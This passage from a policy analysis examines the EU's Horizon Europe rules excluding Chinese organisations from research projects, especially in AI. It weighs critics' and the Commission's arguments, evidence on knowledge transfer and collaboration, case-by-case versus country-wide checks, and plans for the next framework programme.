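Organisations cannot avoid these limits by taking part without funding. Israel Innovation Authority's *Restrictions on Participation* explains that when a call restricts participation on security grounds, the restriction also applies to associated partners and subcontractors. The call on federated processing shows how this can hinder cooperation. In 2023 the EU and the United States planned to work together on exactly this kind of research, training a model without moving the underlying data, but an American university could now join the call only if its conditions named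 the United States.

### Research security outside Horizon Europe

These rules apply only to EU-funded projects. National governments supply most of Europe's public research money, and a university that loses a Chinese partner in a Horizon project may keep the same partner in a nationally funded one. In May 2024 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, tried to narrow such differences with a non-binding recommendation on research security.

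The Recommendation asks governments to develop a national approach, coordinate their research, trade, foreign affairs and security officials, and set up an advice service for universities. It asks funders to make security part of the application process, so that applicants identify risks before they receive funding and agree on safeguards proportionate to those risks. It asks universities to check prospective partners (for military ties, for example), make someone responsible for research security, train their staff, and limit access to sensitive laboratories and data.

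It also recommends that universities judge risk by weighing together their own strengths and weaknesses, the field of research, the partner's country and the partner itself. The approach is meant to be "country-agnostic", looking for risks wherever they come from, and to respect academic freedom and avoid discrimination.

The Horizon Europe rules of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that advice, since they name one country and exclude its organisations in advance. The Commission can defend having a simple rule, because officials handling thousands of applications need one they can apply quickly, whereas a university can spend weeks looking into a single partner. But a simple rule could also have been based on types of institution, as the MIIT ban is, or on fields of research.

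The Commission wants to go beyond voluntary advice. According to CEIAS, it had announced by November 2025 that it would give research security a legal basis through the European Research Area Act, a planned law on the EU's common market for research and researchers. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the Act. Until they do, the Recommendation's advice that universities check their partners is not binding, although some national laws are stricter.

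## The case against a broad exclusion, and where the sides differ

Critics of the exclusion want different things. European university bodies mostly object to how officials handle risk. Some analysts accept restrictions but want them narrower, and Chinese media want the EU to drop the ban.

### What the critics argue

According to Caixin's *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026), the sociologist Joy Zhang accepts that the EU's worries about intellectual property are valid but thinks its response is misguided, because theft is more of a problem for companies than for basic research. The 2026 rules extended the ban from near-market projects to most research projects, where by this reasoning there is less to steal. The argument is weaker for AI than for many fields, since companies often join research consortia and a new training method can go from a paper into a product within months.

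Beatrice Plazzotta, a Commission business analyst, defends the exclusion in Nature's *Why Europe barred China from flagship Horizon research programmes* (2026), saying that the EU has to "pay attention to what we do and who we collaborate with". According to the article, China has denied American accusations that it steals trade secrets, and its science ministry did not answer Nature's requests for comment.

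University bodies worry more about how security rules change universities' behaviour. In the European University Association's *Research security and universities*, Sergiu-Matei Lucaci warns that if governments come to see military uses in everything, universities will stop managing risks and adopt a "generalised risk aversion", in which even fundamental research looks like a potential weapon. Similarly, Famprikezi's *Report on Research Security* (2025), written for Science Europe, an association of European research funders, calls the risks of international collaboration "unavoidable" and discusses how to reduce them.

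Among the analysts, CEIAS recounts the German and Dutch university cases and still concludes that full decoupling from China is neither feasible nor desirable. It wants transparency, background checks and "selective restriction", and it warned in November 2025 that the draft rules leaned too far towards control. But its examples of problems that Europe cannot solve without China are pandemics, climate change and food security. The final rules leave much climate and food research open, so CEIAS and the Commission may differ little on AI. The ISDP (2026) policy brief objects to the language of the debate. It argues that when officials talk of "balancing" openness against security, researchers see security as a constraint on their work and have less reason to help with it.

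The Chinese criticism goes furthest. In *Excluding China from 'Horizon Europe' Backfires*, published by the state-linked Science and Technology Daily, Zhong and Hu (2026) call the security rationale contradictory because Horizon Europe funds only civilian work. This is a poor argument, because civilian projects can produce things with military uses. Their better argument is that the EU is shutting out partners in fields where China is strong.

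The commentary in Caixin, a commercial outlet, adds that Europe's real weakness is turning research into products. European companies spend 1.2% of GDP on research and development, against 2.3% in the United States and 2.6% in China, and excluding Chinese partners does nothing to change that. It also argues that past exclusions backfired, and that China built its Beidou satellite navigation system because Europe pushed it out of Galileo, the EU's own system. But China launched its first Beidou satellites in 2000, three years before it joined Galileo, so exclusion can at most have sped the project up.

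### How much knowledge leaks through EU projects?

There seems to be no public estimate of how much sensitive knowledge has reached China through Horizon Europe. Sceptics think the amount is small because universities publish most of what they find. Laurenceson and Sun (2026), writing about Australia, point out that most university science and engineering is fundamental research, which researchers intend to share, so an intelligence officer does not need a covert operation to obtain it.

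An Australian inquiry gives them some support. The Australian Research Council, the country's main public funder of non-medical research, investigated 32 academics accused of espionage and grant fraud after they joined China's Thousand Talents recruitment programme. It found no evidence of intellectual property theft or national security problems, according to Times Higher Education's *Australia ‘oversimplifies’ China research collaboration risks*.

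Theft, however, is narrower than the "unwanted transfer" that worries the Commission. A Chinese engineer might learn in a joint project why one way of training a drone's vision system keeps failing, and later pass the lesson to a military institute. The engineer may have broken no law and taken no document, so an inquiry into theft would find nothing. The lesson also wouldn't appear in the project's published papers, which tend to describe what worked.

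A better argument for the sceptics is that China has many other ways to obtain the same knowledge. *Recalibrating the EU's research and innovation engagement with China*, from the German China think tank MERICS, cites research on China's global network of science diplomats and its sophisticated system for gathering open information, which help to identify foreign technology for acquisitions and partnerships. *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that Chinese institutions recruit researchers from Western universities.

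Another recent case also did not involve EU funding. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued a public alert about the China General Technology Research Institution, which it linked directly to China's Ministry of State Security. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) reported that MI5 had identified more than 100 academics working on projects funded by the institution, in subjects including AI, cybersecurity and steganography (hiding messages inside other data). EU rules on who may join a Horizon project would not have stopped this research, because the money came from China.

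The exclusion also does not cover ordinary co-authorship, the hiring of Chinese graduates or nationally funded projects. According to *Weaving a cocoon to imprison itself* (Laurenceson and Sun, 2026), the US National Science Foundation has proposed a much broader rule that would ban its grant recipients from nearly all collaboration with China. That ban would apply to researchers' work outside the funded project, which the EU rule does not.

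None of this proves that Horizon projects were safe. Closing one channel, particularly a publicly funded one, can be worthwhile even if others stay open. But a Chinese partner excluded from a monitored EU project may turn up in a private arrangement that officials know less about, which would make the problem harder to see.

Outsiders can't settle this at present. *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, a RUSI commentary carried by Wired-Gov, calls the threat to British universities "sustained and serious" but concedes that anonymised case studies do not persuade academics. The Commission could produce better evidence from its own records. It could match past AI projects that had Chinese partners with similar projects that had none, and check whether the partners later filed patents or published with military institutes on the same techniques. Such a study would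 miss secret uses, so intelligence agencies would have to supply part of the answer.

### What does Europe lose?

In late 2025, Chinese organisations were participants or partners in about 107 of the programme's many thousands of projects, according to CEIAS's count from the Commission's public database. The EU had already closed innovation actions to Chinese organisations by then, so a fully open programme might have had more Chinese involvement.

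It is unclear how many of the 107 involved AI. CEIAS mentions sustainable agriculture, energy storage and climate change, but gives no breakdown by field. If those examples are typical, the 2026 rules cut off fairly few AI projects, and both the danger and the loss are smaller than the debate suggests. Anyone with access to the database could count the AI projects in a few days, and it is odd that neither side has used such a count more.

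Joint papers are a wider measure of cooperation. Zhong and Hu cite a December 2025 study by the data company Clarivate, which found that Chinese and EU researchers are steadily writing more papers together. Other researchers now cite these papers about as often as those by American and EU teams. However, the figures cover all fields, and most of the papers will have had no Horizon funding, so the collaboration behind them can continue.

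Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that international co-authorship in Chinese research fell after 2018. This finding and the previous one can both be true if Wagner's figures, which are in percentage points, are shares of China's output. For example, if China went from 100 papers with 25 foreign collaborations to 200 papers with 40, the number of joint papers would rise but their share would fall from 25% to 20%. Wagner's data also include work with Americans, which political pressure hit hard in those years.

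Her comparison of 27 fields is harder to reconcile with the case for restriction. In sensitive fields such as physics and materials science, the decline was only 3 to 6 percentage points, but in nursing and dentistry it was 8 to 24. Scientists at the research frontier kept working together and changed how they described the work. Security policy may therefore have mainly discouraged harmless collaboration. But international collaboration in nursing could have fallen for reasons unrelated to security, and physics is only a rough guide to AI.

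The two sides also make opposite assumptions about who is ahead. The Commission fears that European knowledge will flow to China. Zhong and Hu reply that China held 60% of the world's AI patents by 2025 and that models such as DeepSeek have won international acclaim. Patent counts are a poor measure of quality, but if Chinese groups do lead in a subject, a joint project should bring more knowledge into Europe than it lets out. The balance probably differs between projects. Europe may gain knowledge overall from working with a Chinese language-model group, but lose it through a project in which a European robotics group shares years of factory data.

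Critics argue that China need not steal research that Europeans publish. By the same logic, Europeans should lose little from the exclusion, because they can read Chinese papers and download DeepSeek's models without a Chinese partner. Beyond published research, a joint project mostly gives partners unpublished know-how. This is both the main scientific benefit of working together and the main security risk, so it is hard to argue that Europe loses a great deal but China would have gained almost nothing.

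A real test would compare the later work of European AI teams that had Chinese partners before 2026 with that of similar teams that had none. This will take some years, because projects that began under the old rules are still producing papers.

### A country-wide rule or a judgement on each project?

The EU's own 2024 recommendation to universities favours judging each partnership on its risks. In Britain, a government service has advised universities on the security of particular collaborations since March 2022, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). Universities still do much of the checking themselves. Times Higher Education's *Academics' time increasingly taken up with research security* reports that a 2023 survey put their spending on it at nearly £11 million a year. That is a modest sum for a sector with billions in research income.

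Britain's checks have had mixed results. *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that British MPs want a better-resourced system, which they think would let universities build lucrative links with China without compromising national security. The MI5 alert is harder to answer, because British universities had already invested in checks. Wonkhe points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that universities struggle to trace who ultimately pays for a foreign partner's work. A country-wide rule only requires officials to know where an organisation is established.

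Lucaci sees a dilemma in case-by-case checks. If funders specify every risk for applicants to assess, they add to the paperwork that everyone wants to cut. If they leave researchers to assess the risks themselves without much training, some will get it wrong, and it is unclear who is liable after a breach. The Commission has promised a centre of expertise on research security, an online platform for checking partners and a common method for testing how well research organisations handle security risks. If these work, it would be harder to defend a blanket rule by arguing that officials have no time to look at individual cases.

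Opponents of tighter controls often say the controls scare researchers away from lawful work. The newest evidence is a University of Manchester study of British academics, funded by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, and reported in September 2026 in Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026). According to the Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration*, the plan was to use publication records to find academics who work with colleagues abroad, send them a large survey about their awareness and concerns, and interview some of them in depth. An October summary in TransforM's *Understanding Academic Responses to Research Security* (2026) still calls the evidence on how such measures affect academic practice "limited". It says the best ways to make security part of academic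 life are raising awareness and involving colleagues.

This design can show how academics regard security measures and how they say they have responded. It is less suited to measuring how much collaboration the measures prevented, because people may give security as the reason for ending a partnership that was failing anyway. Also, the study concerns British measures, which are a different kind of policy from the EU's exclusion.

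That difference weakens the study as an argument against the exclusion. Britain mostly relies on advice and case-by-case checks, the approach that many critics want the EU to adopt. Researchers who are unsure whether a partnership will pass may drop it to be safe, and this uncertainty is probably worse under a flexible system than under a published ban. The ban would also deter permitted collaboration if universities took it as a signal to avoid Chinese partners even in the areas that the Commission left open, but nobody has yet measured this effect.

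Individual judgement can also become an unwritten country rule, which applicants cannot read or challenge as they could a published ban. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, describes two randomised survey experiments with the kind of scientists and officials who decide what gets funded. The experiments found that geopolitical pressure affects how these people judge proposals, beyond any formal policy.

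Both approaches can burden people who have done nothing wrong. Most scholars of Chinese heritage in an Australian survey said that security concerns were affecting research. They agreed with the reasons for the security measures but not with how institutions applied them, according to Times Higher Education's *Most Chinese academics say security concerns affecting research* (2026).

A compromise would be to ban named institutions and check the rest. Naming an institution can have legal force, because Britain's National Security Act makes it an offence to assist a foreign intelligence service if one ought reasonably to know one is doing so. After the MI5 alert, an academic who works with the institution it named can hardly claim not to have known. But lists go out of date, and that institution already uses a second name.

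The Commission could test the alternatives fairly easily by running its planned partner checks on a sample of Chinese organisations from past AI projects. If nearly all failed, the country-wide rule would save a lot of work and exclude few partners that would have passed. If most passed, the Commission would need to explain why Chinese law makes even a clean record insufficient. It could also publish how many exceptions it grants, and why.

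### Who will count as a trusted partner after 2027?

The next framework programme, FP10, will run from 2028 to 2034, and the dispute over it is mainly about how to treat friendly countries. The Commission has proposed a budget of EUR 175 billion, nearly double the current one, and would allow dual-use research. It promised to stay open to "like-minded global partners" but said that Europe "cannot afford to be naive" (quoted in Asaf, 2026, *Will the next Horizon Europe be anything non-EU states want to join?*). It might review projects for security, restrict who takes part and where the work happens, and limit access to the results. These measures could apply to Britain or Japan as well as to China.

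AI research is especially exposed because the Commission wants to tie Pillar II closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund for strategic industries, and digital technology is one of the four themes they would share. It is not yet clear whether an associated country would need a second agreement and a second payment to take part fully in that work.

The member states' position leaves much of this for later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Decision on establishing the Specific Programme* (2025), a compromise text from December of that year, would require each work programme to set out which projects have special rules on research security and on the ownership and transfer of results. Governments would keep a say, because a committee of national representatives would vote on most of these programmes. But a foreign university would learn the rules for a particular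 AI topic only when the Commission published the relevant work programme.

The European Parliament's industry and research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026. It wants EUR 200 billion and, according to the European University Association's *European Parliament committee votes for an ambitious, independent and research-driven Horizon Europe*, the recognition of "trusted partners". The association welcomes this as a boost for international cooperation. The practical effect will depend on who qualifies and whether trusted partners can enter sensitive calls, which are both still undecided. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the final law.

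The Russell Group in Britain and the German U15, which represent leading research universities with money at stake, want trusted associated countries such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland to have full access to calls and to keep their observer role in running Pillar II. They object to "EU preference", the idea of favouring organisations, facilities and activities in member states, partly because the EU has already excluded Britain from some calls. The groups say in Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could ‘weaken collaboration with UK’* (2026) that Britain can enter the vast majority of current calls, but that the EU excluded it from most quantum calls in 2024 and most space calls in 2026–27.

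Supporters of preference can answer that the EU should make sure the technologies it pays for are available to it in a crisis, and that an associated government can change its policies or leave. Another concern is fairness within the EU, where Asaf reports fears that strong universities from outside will crowd out member states that are weaker in research. Emanuel Kulczycki, a researcher in Berlin, told her that funding driven by competitiveness already favours institutions with good networks.

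Distant partners have more reason to hesitate, because most of them can join only Pillar II, where the restrictions would apply. Researchers at the University of St Andrews found that many non-EU countries already feel like an afterthought, and one participant feared a "very closed club". Futao Huang, an education researcher in Japan, sees new opportunities in AI and energy, but expects some Japanese universities to hold back if the EU closes too many subjects or if the projects serve European interests more than Japanese ones. New Zealand is keener, and an official there spoke of a "strong appetite" for the restricted calls on space and cybersecurity.

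Jan Palmowski, who heads the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities, raised a practical difficulty with Asaf. A Swiss, an Austrian and an Italian university might apply together, and an official might then decide that their project has military uses and remove the Swiss university. The other two would lose a partner they chose for its expertise, and under the current rule of three they would no longer have a valid consortium. The EU expects to finish the detailed rules by late 2027, and the first calls after that will show how many AI topics are open to every associated country.
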